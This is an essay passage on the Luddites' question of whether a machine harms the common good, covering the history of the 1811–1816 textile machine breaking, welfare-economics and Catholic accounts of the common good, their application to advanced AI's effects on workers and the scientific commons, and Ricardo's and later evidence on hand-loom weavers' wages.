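# The Luddite question and advanced AI: judging a technology by the common good

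## The Luddites and the question they asked of machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke selected machines between 1811 and 1816 and signed their letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a fictional leader. They came from three trades, in the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire, and most were skilled men. In March 1812 one of their letter writers demanded an Act of Parliament against machinery "hurtful to Commonality", meaning the community at large. The Luddite question is whether a technology harms the common good, and anyone can ask it of any technology. "Luddite" is now an insult for people who dislike new devices, although many of the original Luddites worked a machine for their living.

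People now ask the Luddites' question of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of the day and the more capable ones their developers aim to build. A general system can do many kinds of mental work, from drafting a letter to writing a computer program, whereas a shearing frame could only shear cloth. Whether a test from 1812 suits such systems depends on what the test was, which takes some history to explain.

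### Three trades and their machines

Luddism began among the framework knitters, or stockingers, of Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire, who knitted stockings on a hand-worked machine called the stocking frame. The frame was an old machine that the hosiery trade had used since about 1600, as Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, a survey of English machine breaking. Many knitters rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work and paid for it by the piece.

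The knitters objected to a change in how hosiers used the machines. In *Writings of the Luddites*, an edition of the movement's letters and proclamations, Binfield (2004) names two grievances. Some hosiers had introduced wide frames, which produced large amounts of cheap knitted material to be cut and sewn into stockings, whereas a properly made stocking came off the frame in one seamless piece. Some also employed "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. Both practices lowered the rate for the job, and the knitters also complained that shoddy stockings ruined the trade's reputation. Some employers paid in goods, and the knitters wanted money instead.

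In the West Riding of Yorkshire, most Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth. They used hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds to cut the nap, the raised fibres on the surface, until the cloth was smooth enough to sell. The gig mill raised the nap so that it was easier to cut, and a sixteenth-century law from the reign of Edward VI prohibited it. The shearing frame did the cutting itself, with less skilled labour and, in Binfield's account, a poorer finish. Croppers had more to fear from the machine itself than stockingers did, because a wide frame still needed a knitter, while a shearing frame left little need for the skills a cropper had spent seven years learning.

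The third group were the handloom cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire. Factory owners there were bringing in steam-powered looms and using them to lower the wages of skilled weavers. These looms stood in large factories, so breaking them took a crowd, which often came straight from a food riot. Binfield has also found papers indicating that Luddites around Manchester acted on behalf of cotton spinners.

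Machines were only one cause of the textile workers' hardship. Britain was at war with Napoleonic France, and the government's Orders in Council, which barred trade with France and its allies, had closed foreign markets to British cloth. Harvests were also bad. Navickas, in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*, puts the price of wheat in May 1812 at 126 shillings a quarter, double the average of the 1790s. Binfield thinks that expensive food and lost trade hurt the workers more than machinery did, and that they attacked machines because machines were within reach. Anyone using the Luddites as evidence about technology has to account for these other causes.

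The choice of targets, though, shows how particular the grievance against machines was. On the night of 10 November 1811, a band attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, near Nottingham. One of the attackers died of a gunshot. The others broke in and destroyed every wide frame and the household furniture, but left the standard frames alone. Griffin reports that within weeks bands were also breaking some standard frames, where the owner paid reduced rates or had put women to work on them. A frame might therefore survive in one workshop while a band destroyed an identical one in the next village. The objection to women workers also shows that the frame-breakers had a fairly narrow idea of who was entitled to a living from the trade.

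Workers were breaking machines selectively before the Luddites. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) describes how Lancashire crowds between 1778 and 1780 spared spinning jennies (machines that spin several threads at once) with twenty-four spindles or fewer, but destroyed larger ones, which suited only factories. Griffin adds the case of the scribbling engine, which prepared fleece for spinning. Yorkshire workers initially opposed it but came to accept it because it fitted into the small workshops where they already did the job by hand. In the West Country, where scribbling was a separate trade for specialist men, workers fought it hard. Hobsbawm's explanation is that workers cared about unemployment and their customary standard of life, which for them included freedom and dignity as well as wages, and weren't much interested either way in technical progress in the abstract.

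### Petitions, hammers and the gallows

Textile workers had first sought protection through the law. In 1778 the stockingers petitioned Parliament to regulate their trade. When the resulting bill failed, a crowd sacked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them, and broke about 300 of his frames. In 1802 cloth workers in Wiltshire tried and failed to have gig mills and shearing frames declared a legal nuisance. A society of 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers campaigned to extend the old apprenticeship law to the new weaving shops. Parliament instead repealed the rule against unapprenticed labour in the woollen trades in 1809.

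Weavers in the north fared no better. Griffin mentions a petition that supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures, and a select committee of 1808 that gave the petitioners nothing of substance. Soldiers shot two weavers dead at a mass meeting in St George's Fields, Manchester. A two-week strike won a 20 per cent pay rise, but employers took it back when trade slumped in late 1810. Striking was also a crime. The Combination Act of 1800, reprinted by Marxists Internet Archive in *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, made it an offence even to attend a meeting to make a forbidden agreement about work, and magistrates could jail offenders for up to three months.

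The stockingers began in 1811 by disabling frames rather than breaking them. In February and early March they entered workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and pulled out the jack-wires, which a frame needs to knit. They left the wires in local churches and promised to return them if the hosiers paid fair prices and stopped making cut-up stockings. The hosiers did not agree. On 11 March a large crowd gathered in Nottingham market place to complain. Magistrates dispersed it, but that evening part of the crowd went to Arnold and smashed about sixty frames. According to Binfield, the name Ludd dates from that attack. An unconfirmed story traces it to a Leicestershire youth who attacked his stocking frames with a hammer in 1779.

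A public meeting on 26 March condemned the attacks but agreed to put piece rates back up, and after a few more raids the summer was quiet. In the autumn, after a bad harvest, the machine-breaking began again and spread to Derbyshire and Leicestershire. While the attacks continued, knitters and hosiers negotiated in public in December 1811, partly through the two Nottingham newspapers, but reached no lasting settlement. Nottingham's officials and leading hosiers set up a secret committee with £2,000 to pay informers. On 23 December someone writing as "King Lud" replied with a note threatening death to anyone who gave information to the "Silley Committee". The National Archives reproduces the note in *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

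The attacks spread to Yorkshire in the new year. Croppers broke shearing frames near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812, and within weeks they had cleared the frames from most of the small shops, either by wrecking them or by frightening owners into taking them down. They then turned to the big mills. About 300 men attacked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on 9 April. Two nights later some 150 tried to storm William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where soldiers were waiting, and two of the attackers died. On 28 April a group of Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. In Lancashire during the same weeks, people rioted over food, raided a steam-powered factory at Edgley and, on 24 April, attacked the power-loom mill at Westhoughton. Hannah Smith, a woman of fifty-four, overturned a cart of potatoes in Manchester that month. A court treated this as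 highway robbery, and she was hanged in May.

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, a larger force, Hobsbawm notes, than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. It also changed the law on frame breaking. The heaviest penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and ministers proposed death. According to Hansard's report of the Commons debate, one supporter of the bill conceded that the decline of trade was the main cause of the disorder, and hoped the House would look into it once the disturbances were over. Another supporter thought the threat of hanging would deter frame breakers in this case.

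The poet Lord Byron, then twenty-four, gave his first speech in the House of Lords against the bill on 27 February 1812. He told the peers that he had travelled in some of the most oppressed provinces of Turkey and had seen no misery there to match what he found on returning to England. He also asked how the law could punish a district where so many people sided with the frame breakers: "Can you commit a whole country to their own prisons?" The bill received royal assent on 20 March. It covered the stocking and lace frames used in the Midlands and was temporary, and Parliament replaced it at the end of 1813.

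The harshest punishments came in Yorkshire, where a special court at York tried more than sixty men in January 1813. Many had no real connection with the movement, and about half went free. Seventeen were hanged, including George Mellor and two others for the murder of Horsfall, after a fourth man in the ambush turned informer. Others were transported to the colonies. Luddism was already fading by then. Binfield credits the soldiers and spies, but also the end of the Orders in Council, somewhat cheaper food, and some employers' concessions on wages and the use of machines. Frame breaking flared up again in the Midlands in 1814 and 1816.

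### What the Luddites were after

Hobsbawm wrote his essay against historians who saw machine breaking as a pointless frenzy. He called it "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase that has stuck. Framework knitters found it hard to sustain a strike because they worked in ones and twos in scattered cottages, had no strike fund, and could not stop a hungry neighbour from taking work at a lower rate. Breaking the frames stopped the work because nobody else could use them. Hobsbawm found this point in an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. The knitters were then striking against a firm whose men mostly owned their own frames, so refusing to work was enough. The clerk thought that against the many firms that rented frames out, destroying the frames had probably been the knitters' most effective weapon.

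On this reading, the workers attacked frames to gain leverage in a dispute over pay. Hobsbawm even says that the Midlands outbreaks of 1811 and 1812 were not directed against new machinery at all. The jack-wires in the churches support his view, but the wide frames at Bulwell fit it less well, because the band there deliberately singled out one type of machine. Hobsbawm also recognised a second kind of wrecking, aimed at labour-saving machines as such, and thought the croppers had pursued it more stubbornly than other trades.

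In *The Making of the English Working Class*, E. P. Thompson (1963) treats Luddism as one episode in the decades between 1780 and 1832, when most English working people came to feel that they had interests in common against their rulers and employers. He calls it a "crisis point", at which the state was dismantling the old protective laws and imposing laissez-faire (the doctrine that government should leave masters and markets alone) on working people who thought this wrong. The record of petitions and repealed statutes supports him. He concedes that the Luddites' hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but denies that the outcome settles the argument, because "we are not at the end of social evolution ourselves".

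Richard Jones, a research student whose work the University of Cambridge (2012) publicised for the bicentenary, doubts that the Luddites represented the working class. He argues that they were an elite of craftsmen with local complaints who felt that a long apprenticeship entitled them to a living. Machines had displaced many unskilled workers long before, and those workers had little reason to join. The British textile industry employed a million people, but he estimates that there were never more than a couple of thousand Luddites. Most raids involved four to ten men.

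Those figures include only the men who went out at night, not the people who sympathized with them. Hobsbawm observes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced any Luddites, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. He takes this silence as a sign of sympathy. Some of it was surely fear, given King Lud's threats against informers. But small employers also had reason to dislike the new machines, which mostly strengthened their largest competitors. In the Lancashire valley of Rossendale, merchants and manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them.

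Navickas distrusts any single story, whether about class or about the road to democracy. In the district around Horbury, she finds the attack on Foster's mill mixed up with older local quarrels. An enclosure Act of 1809 had made common land there private, and the Foster family received a substantial share. In July 1811, nine months before the attack, constables arrested four labourers for pulling down a wall that closed off a road. In 1812 the Luddites drilled at night on the roads and moors nearby, which Navickas reads as a way of taking the land back for a few hours. She admits that her evidence for rural Luddism is impressionistic, and nobody can prove that the men who resented the wall were the men who broke the frames. Still, she shows why a person in Horbury might have seen the mill and the fence as parts of the same injury. She agrees with Hobsbawm that workers usually chose their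 targets with some thought.

### From a threat to a question

The wording of the Luddite question comes from a letter by an unknown writer to a Mr Smith of Hill End in Yorkshire, who owned shearing frames. The letter became public on 9 March 1812, and Linebaugh's *Ned Ludd & Queen Mab* prints its closing lines from Binfield's edition. Signing for "the General of the Army of Redressers", with Ned Ludd as clerk, the writer told Smith that the army would not lay down its arms until the House of Commons passed "an Act to put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality". He also wanted the Commons to repeal the law for hanging frame breakers, which did not yet have royal assent. "We petition no more", he went on, "fighting must."

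Much of the letter is bluster. Its author claimed that 2,782 people in Huddersfield alone stood ready to destroy machines and burn their owners' buildings, which is more than Jones allows for the whole country, and he hoped for help from Napoleon. His demand is more careful. He wanted to put down machinery *that* was hurtful, which leaves room for machinery that was not. The standard frames left intact at Bulwell also suggest this reading, though his words could mean that all machinery does harm.

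"Commonality", an old word often spelled "commonalty", could mean a whole people or the common people as distinct from their rulers. A letter writer addressing the House of Commons may well have meant both. Linebaugh also connects the word with the commons, the land and customary rights that villagers shared, and sees the factory and the enclosed field as part of the same dispossession. The letter's closing lines do not mention land. What Navickas found at Horbury makes his reading plausible for that part of Yorkshire, but "the community at large" is the safer translation, and the word has that sense from here on.

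Without the threat, the Luddites' demand becomes a question about whether a machine harms the community. Answering it requires first specifying the machine and how it is used. The croppers could name the shearing frame. The stockingers' case was harder because they objected mostly to the rates hosiers paid and the training hosiers required of their workers. An Act against wide frames would not have stopped hosiers from hiring "colts", workers who had not served a full apprenticeship, but a rule about wages and apprenticeship could have done so without restricting any machine.

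Judging a technology by the common good also requires deciding whose good counts. The writer to Mr Smith spoke for the commonality, but he most plainly represented the skilled finishers of woollen cloth. A woman who found work on a wide frame and a labourer who could afford only seamed stockings also belonged to the community. *Why did the Luddites protest?*, from The National Archives, reproduces a handbill printed in Manchester that same month, which defended the machines by considering, trade by trade, who was really injured. The Luddites may have been right that their loss was everyone's loss, but they needed to argue for that claim, and a threatening letter was not the place to do it.

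Judging harm also requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened otherwise. For a cropper in 1812, this might be the trade as it stood before the war, the same war and bread prices without shearing frames, or the same frames owned by masters who kept to the old terms. The frame looks worst against the first, because that comparison attributes to it the damage done by the Orders in Council and the harvest. The length of time considered matters too, since a machine that ruins a town for ten years may benefit its people's grandchildren, and what happened to textile workers' pay after 1812 has long been disputed.

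Finally, someone has to decide which machines to allow. In practice the mill owner decided, by buying the frames. Hobsbawm argues that most of public opinion was against the innovating employer, who won because the state backed him. The Luddites decided for themselves at night, workshop by workshop, and answered to nobody for their mistakes. The man who wrote to Mr Smith talked of fighting, but he wanted the House of Commons to judge by statute which machines did harm. In the Commons, the one supporter of the hanging bill who blamed the decay of trade had already put that enquiry off until the country was quiet.

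## Whose good counts as the common good

In an invented town of 100 households, each starting with £50 a year, a new machine makes cloth cheaper. Ninety households each save £2 a year on clothing. The other ten finish cloth by hand for a living, and each loses £15 a year in wages. The example leaves out most of what matters in a real town, but it shows how people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it hurt the commonality.

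### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest account treats the common good as a total. Ninety households gain £180 between them and ten lose £150, so the town is £30 better off and, by this measure, the machine serves the common good. This view owes much to the nineteenth-century utilitarians, who judged policies by the happiness they produced. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that they believed happiness could in theory be measured like weight and compared between people, so one person's gain could cancel another's loss.

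Pounds are a poor measure of happiness, though. Losing £15 takes away nearly a third of a family's income and may mean less food, while an extra £2 may buy a second shirt. If a pound lost by the ten matters more than 1.2 times as much as a pound gained by the ninety, the total is negative. Nobody knows the right figure. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. He pointed out that any total needs weights, and that equal weights are only one choice among many.

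Total welfare is also not limited to one community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, classical utilitarians weigh the pleasures and pains of every creature that can feel them. They would therefore count cloth finishers in the next town who lose customers to the new machine as much as anyone else. For this reason, the entry distinguishes total welfare from the common good, which consists of the interests that members of a community have a duty to look after for one another and the facilities that serve those interests.

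### Whether the winners could pay

In the 1930s some economists wanted to judge policies without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Their standard example was the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and cost landowners money. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued that one could say the community had gained overall only by assuming that everyone affected was equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins thought economists had no justification for assuming this.

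Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they could do without it. They need only ask whether the winners could repay the losers in full and still come out ahead. Hicks took up the idea the same year, and the test is now named after both men. In the town, the machine passes the test, because the ninety could repay the ten by handing over about £1.67 each and would still keep 33p each.

The machine passes the test whether or not anyone pays compensation. Kaldor, whom Feldman quotes, called actual payment "a political question" on which an economist could hardly give an opinion. If the ninety do pay, nobody is worse off, and most of the complaint against the machine disappears. If they keep the money, the ten are £15 poorer, and knowing that they could have been compensated is little comfort. The test is useful for showing what the town can afford, but a community may leave a great deal of harm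 unrepaired even when it has the money to repair it.

Hicks wrote that because reformers had rarely compensated anyone, "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, and to count the cost of that plan. In the town there is only £30 to spare. If collecting taxes and the work lost because of them cost more than that in total, the winners could not repay the losers and still come out ahead.

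But Hicks did not think that losers always deserved compensation. In a footnote he considered the "hard-boiled" view that people should have allowed for the risk, and he judged it probably decisive for inventions. A cropper could have answered that the law still prohibited gig mills and unapprenticed labour when he began his seven-year apprenticeship. He had some excuse for not foreseeing that Parliament would stop protecting his trade.

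The test also has a logical fault, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. When a change gives society more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass the test. Installing shearing frames could pass because the winners could compensate the losers, and smashing them could then pass because those who would gain from their removal could compensate everyone else. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The contradiction cannot arise in the town of 100 households, where money is the only good anyone counts.

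### Starting from the worst off

In 1971, the American philosopher John Rawls proposed another standard, the difference principle, which permits inequalities in a society's institutions only if they make the prospects of the least advantaged group as good as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers define the common good by this principle. In the town, ten households fall from £50 to £35 and become the worst off, so the machine fails this test if nothing else changes. The verdict can depend on what happens to the £30 surplus, as these figures show for a town where transfers cost nothing.

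| Yearly income | Before the machine | Machine, no payment | Losers repaid | Surplus shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 | £50 | £52 | £50.33 | £50.30 |
| Each of the 10 | £50 | £35 | £50 | £50.30 |
| Whole town | £5,000 | £5,030 | £5,030 | £5,030 |

A follower of Rawls would choose the last column, because the poorest household does best there. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer any of the last three.

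The verdict also depends on who was poorest to start with. If the cloth finishers had £70 a year and everyone else had £40, and the machine left the finishers with £55 and the rest with £42, the worst off would have gained. Richard Jones's view that the Luddites were an elite of craftsmen makes this a serious possibility for the croppers, though less so for knitters who rented their frames and went hungry.

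Rawls designed the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for judging individual machines. It compares the life prospects of people born into different social positions. A Rawlsian would more naturally ask whether, when new machines arrive, the laws on tax, schooling and relief do as much as they can for people at the bottom. Rawls also used "common good" more narrowly. Santa Clara University's *The Common Good* quotes his definition, general conditions that are "equally to everyone's advantage". For him these were chiefly equal liberties and a fair chance at the better positions in society, so they would include a cropper's child's chance of learning another trade but not cheap cloth.

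### Conditions in which everyone can flourish

Catholic teaching also looks to shared conditions, but to a wider set. *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), a document of the Second Vatican Council, defines the common good as the sum of the social conditions that give groups and individuals "ready access to their own fulfillment". It lists food, clothing, shelter, education and employment among the things a human life requires. The machine makes clothing cheaper but takes away paid work, so the list alone is not enough to judge whether the machine serves the common good.

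In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on AI, Leo XIV (2026) describes the common good as a "plus" that comes from the way people's efforts and decisions affect one another, and denies that it is a sum of individual benefits. Judging the machine then requires facts that the £30 figure doesn't include. Suppose that the ten finishers trained most of the town's apprentices, and that the parish gave little poor relief to families without work. The machine might close off the main route into skilled work for the young, and ten families might lose their homes. In a second town with the same gains and losses, the finishers' children might move easily into other trades while poor relief supported their parents through the bad years. On the Catholic account, the machine could be acceptable in the second town but not in the first.

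*The Distinctive Common Good* (2016) defends the traditional idea of the common good against the charge that it is redundant because it adds nothing to the goods of individuals. A sceptic may argue, for example, that a lost apprenticeship is just a loss to a particular young person. The paper's defence draws on Aristotle, who thought that the best life consists partly of activities that people can only carry on together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a university as a modern comparison, because its members maintain libraries and laboratories for a life of learning that none of them could have alone. A trade that teaches its young may be another example.

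Even so, someone who could count every loss would probably capture most of the concerns in the Catholic account. In practice nobody can count everything, and the Catholic account helps because a person who looks first at training, relief and work is less likely to overlook them than one who starts with the price of cloth. But the account yields no figure, so two people can apply it honestly, disagree, and have no agreed way to settle the matter.

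The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) applies the definition to AI. Quoting Pope Francis, it says that technologies which worsen inequality and conflict instead of improving life for all humanity "can never count as true progress". Read strictly, this severe standard would rule out the cloth machine unless the ninety households compensated the ten that lose, because the machine would make an equal town unequal.

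### A trade or the public

The ten households are a minority of the town, and the Luddites were a much smaller minority of Britain. Critics can therefore accuse the Luddites of defending one group's interest and calling it the common good. There is evidence for this. Framework knitters objected to women working the frames as well as to low rates, and the apprenticeship they defended kept other people out of the trade. Everyone bought cloth, but few people made a living from finishing it. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, acknowledges that the Luddites' perspective can look "parochial", although he sympathises with them and thinks the description somewhat unfair.

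One reply is that the people who gained from the machines had sectional interests too. A household that saves £2 on clothing makes a private gain, and so does a mill owner who saves on wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a view of the common good "distributive" if it lets groups press such interests and then settles their competing claims by a principle like Rawls's. On a distributive view, the croppers were entitled to speak for their own interests and went wrong only where they ignored what other groups were owed.

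The charge has more force on what the encyclopedia calls a "communal" view. On this view, citizens debating a trade rule set aside what they stand to gain as members of an industry and consider only interests they share as citizens, such as national security or a productive economy. The Luddites' best argument in these terms was that if Parliament could drop the rules that protected weavers and croppers as soon as employers found them inconvenient, no other trade could rely on the rules that protected it. Rousseau held that nobody can injure one member of a political community without attacking the whole. He was thinking of people's safety and property. A customary wage is neither unless the law has promised it, though the old statutes on apprenticeship and gig mills came fairly close to such a promise.

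The charge therefore applies to some of the Luddites' demands but not others. Keeping women off the frames served the men who already worked them. Any tradesman in the country could have joined the demand that employers obey the apprenticeship law. Leo XIV gives public authorities the task of reconciling "sectoral interests" with justice, which presumes that groups will bring those interests forward. The textile workers had brought theirs forward by petition for more than thirty years before they began breaking machines.

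### Who belongs to the commonality for AI

Users of AI resemble the ninety households that buy cheaper cloth. In its 2025 note, the Vatican hopes for gains in farming, education and medicine. But Leo XIV worries that easy answers weaken people's own judgement, and that simulated affection may gradually lessen their desire for human company. A translator who saves time with AI may also lose a client to it. With AI, the same household can be both a winner and a loser, which the example of the town does not allow for.

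Workers displaced by AI are the nearest equivalent of the ten. How many people AI has put out of work so far is disputed, but the Vatican also points to workers who keep their jobs and find them worse, because they have to match the pace of machines under automated surveillance. Leo XIV regards financial help as necessary in emergencies but insufficient, because he thinks people develop and take part in society through work. Whenever employers introduce AI, he wants them to take verifiable measures to protect jobs, retrain workers and give them a say. If he is right, paying each of the ten £15 would not fully compensate them, and the Kaldor-Hicks test understates their loss, though some of them might still prefer the money.

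People in countries that build no advanced AI are easier to forget. Leo XIV asks who has the power to train AI models and who is "merely subjected to them". He describes rich societies automating quickly while large regions remain stuck with underpaid labour and partial technology, and he mentions the hidden workers, often exploited, who keep AI systems running. People in these countries are also harder to compensate, because a government can tax those who gain within its borders to repay those who lose, but no institution does this worldwide.

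Whether foreigners count depends on how the common good is defined. If it is what fellow citizens owe one another, people abroad may fall outside it, even when a decision made in California takes away their livelihood. The utilitarian total automatically includes them. The Catholic definition also includes them, because the Vatican extended the common good to "the whole human race" in 1965.

Leo XIV wants decisions about AI to take into account future generations, who cannot petition, vote or break a frame. Including them can greatly change the totals. Suppose that the £2 saving lasts for a century, while the losses end after twenty years, when the last of the ten finishers retires. The town gains £600 over the first twenty years and £14,400 over the next eighty, so nearly all of the benefit comes after the finishers have retired. A lasting harm would add up in the same way, so we need to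 know which effects will last before concern for future people can count for or against a technology.

### Enclosing the scientific commons

In October 2026 Williams, who works at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued that AI threatens something that scientists and the public hold in common. He begins with English common land, which a local lord owned but villagers could use for farming, grazing animals and gathering firewood. Between about 1600 and 1800, enclosures like the later one at Horbury made most of this land private, mostly benefiting wealthy landowners. Like E. P. Thompson, Williams calls this robbery, though he grants that commoners had been desperately poor and that some communities agreed to enclosure and gained from it. He thinks the worst part was that the commoners lost a whole way of life along with the land.

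Elinor Ostrom found commons that lasted because their users policed the boundaries and governed themselves. Williams prefers her work to the common belief that commons collapse because everyone takes too much. He regards the scientific literature as a commons of the kind she studied. Reading a paper does not use it up, but the literature still needs protection from people who take shared wealth for private gain or whose contributions do more harm than good. Peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before a journal publishes it, is the main defence against bad contributions.

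Williams thinks AI brings both dangers on an industrial scale. Companies train their models on nearly the entire internet, and he cites research suggesting that this material would be the largest cost of building a model if they had to pay for it. They hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while he estimates that they currently expect to pay the people who wrote the material a few billion, mostly through a single $1.5 billion settlement over books. Other people use AI to swamp the volunteers who maintain shared resources. Open-source software projects receive masses of worthless contributions, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all AI-assisted contributions. Williams also takes seriously the possibility that machines could write papers so much faster than humans that scientists could no longer manage or understand their own literature.

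There are good objections to this. Training a model on a paper leaves the paper where it was, and Williams concedes that in a limited sense the existing commons is untouched. AI also adds to the commons, including what he calls a "staggering array" of new results in mathematics. He answers that most scholars do not work for profit, whereas AI companies aim to make fortunes. This is the weakest step in his argument, since a proof that anyone can read adds to the commons whoever paid for it. His argument about volunteers is stronger, because bad papers use up reviewers' time, which is limited in a way that shared information is not.

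Counting only lost jobs would miss most of this harm. A Wikipedia editor who quits in disgust loses no wages, so the harm wouldn't show up in a tally of money gained and lost, yet everyone who looks things up is slightly worse off. That includes people who have never used AI. Williams hopes this will persuade the public that more than self-interest is at stake. The charge that scientists are protecting their own interests still has some force, because, as Williams himself says, they enjoy high status as the Luddites did, and they too are defending their way of life.

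The enclosure argument also changes what the losers can ask for. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, the gains belong to the winners, who can choose whether to share them. If much of a model's value comes from the people who wrote its training material, those people can claim a share of the gains because they helped create them, even if they have lost no work to AI. Leo XIV reaches a similar view from a different premise, that algorithms and data are among the goods meant for everyone. Because so many people contribute to data, he wants societies to find ways of managing it as a shared good. Neither he nor Williams explains how to divide the proceeds among millions of contributors, most of whom nobody could now identify.

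## Whether the textile machines harmed the common good

The British eventually became much richer than any cropper or stockinger could have expected, and many people take this as proof that the Luddites were wrong about machines. Economists and historians have tried to measure how soon the gains came and who received them. Their best figures are for cotton spinning and weaving, so they cover the Lancashire weavers better than the croppers and stockingers, and they also show heavy losses among people who never broke a machine.

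### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He reasoned that if better machines let the same stockingers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, some stockingers would lose their jobs. But the money that had paid their wages would still exist, and its owner would want to use it to employ people making something else. After the inconvenience of moving to other work, workers would share in the benefit of cheaper goods.

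Two years later he withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had assumed that when a country's net income rose, its gross income must rise too. Net income meant capitalists' profits and landlords' rents, while gross income also included whatever supported the workers. He now thought net income could hold steady or grow while gross income shrank.

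In David Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000. He keeps £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which gives him a profit of £2,000 and leaves £13,000 for the next year's wages. Then he has half the men build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But he can't pay wages with the machine, so once he has taken his £2,000 profit out of the goods, only £5,500 is left for the next year's wages.

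| | Before the machine | Year of building it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

If each worker's wage stays the same, 58 of every 100 workers lose their jobs. The capitalist has no reason to object, because he still makes £2,000, which buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

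He qualified this by saying that a capitalist whose money goes further can save more and hire people again. He added that inventions tend to arrive gradually, so owners pay for machines out of new savings instead of the fund for wages. In that case the demand for labour keeps growing, but more slowly than capital.

Ricardo's example fits cotton poorly in one respect, because his machine halves the output of goods, whereas the cotton industry grew. Britain's imports of raw cotton rose from about 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. A shorter example in the same chapter fits better. A farmer replaces fifty of his hundred men with horses, feeds the horses with what the men used to eat, and gets a bigger harvest. The fifty men are still worse off unless the extra income is large enough to employ them as well.

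In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think that the distress of the hand-loom weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected the theoretical argument in 1817, when the writer John Barton put it to him in a letter. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, which heard plenty of evidence that wages were too low to live on. Their guess is reasonable, though they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his view.

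### The weavers' rise and fall

Machines at first made the hand-loom weavers prosperous. From the 1780s, spinning mills turned out huge amounts of cheap yarn, which raised the demand for weavers. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, worked out what a good weaver earned by taking the price of a standard cotton cloth, subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's other costs, and multiplying by the amount a man could weave, about sixty-one yards a week. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. From the late 1790s, he earned more than the labourer for most of the next twenty years.

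Allen argues that this high pay brought the power loom into use. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful model in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, its shuttle crossed the cloth only 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because a mill ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day, the women who worked it earned less than hand weavers, and a new machine for preparing the yarn let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. If hand weavers had earned less, inventors would have needed to build a much better loom before anyone could profit from it. By 1860 they had built one whose shuttle crossed the cloth 200 times a minute.

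Acemoglu and Johnson use wage figures compiled by an earlier statistician, George Wood. Hand-loom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a drop of more than half after allowing for prices. A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the loss in food. Around 1800, a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 100 pounds of flour or 826 pounds of potatoes. Averaged over four staple foods, the amount he could buy fell from 281 pounds to 103 by the early 1820s. The weavers who gave evidence wanted help from Parliament and may have exaggerated, but unsympathetic witnesses described much the same decline.

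The power loom's role in this fall in pay is less clear than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. By their own figures, Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when there were about 240,000 hand-loom weavers. So few looms, and slow ones, could hardly have halved the weavers' pay by themselves, although employers may have used the threat of them to push rates down. The war had also closed markets. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade as rates fell, up from 184,000 hand-loom weavers in 1806. The case against the machine is much stronger after 1820. Hand weavers' pay had dropped to 75 pence by 1830, and there were at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

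The new mills did not have enough jobs for the weavers hurt by the machines. In 1820 they employed about 11,000 people in weaving, and the average pay of cotton factory workers had barely moved since 1806. Some weavers refused factory work because they valued their independence, but until the 1820s little of it was available to most of them.

### The women who spun

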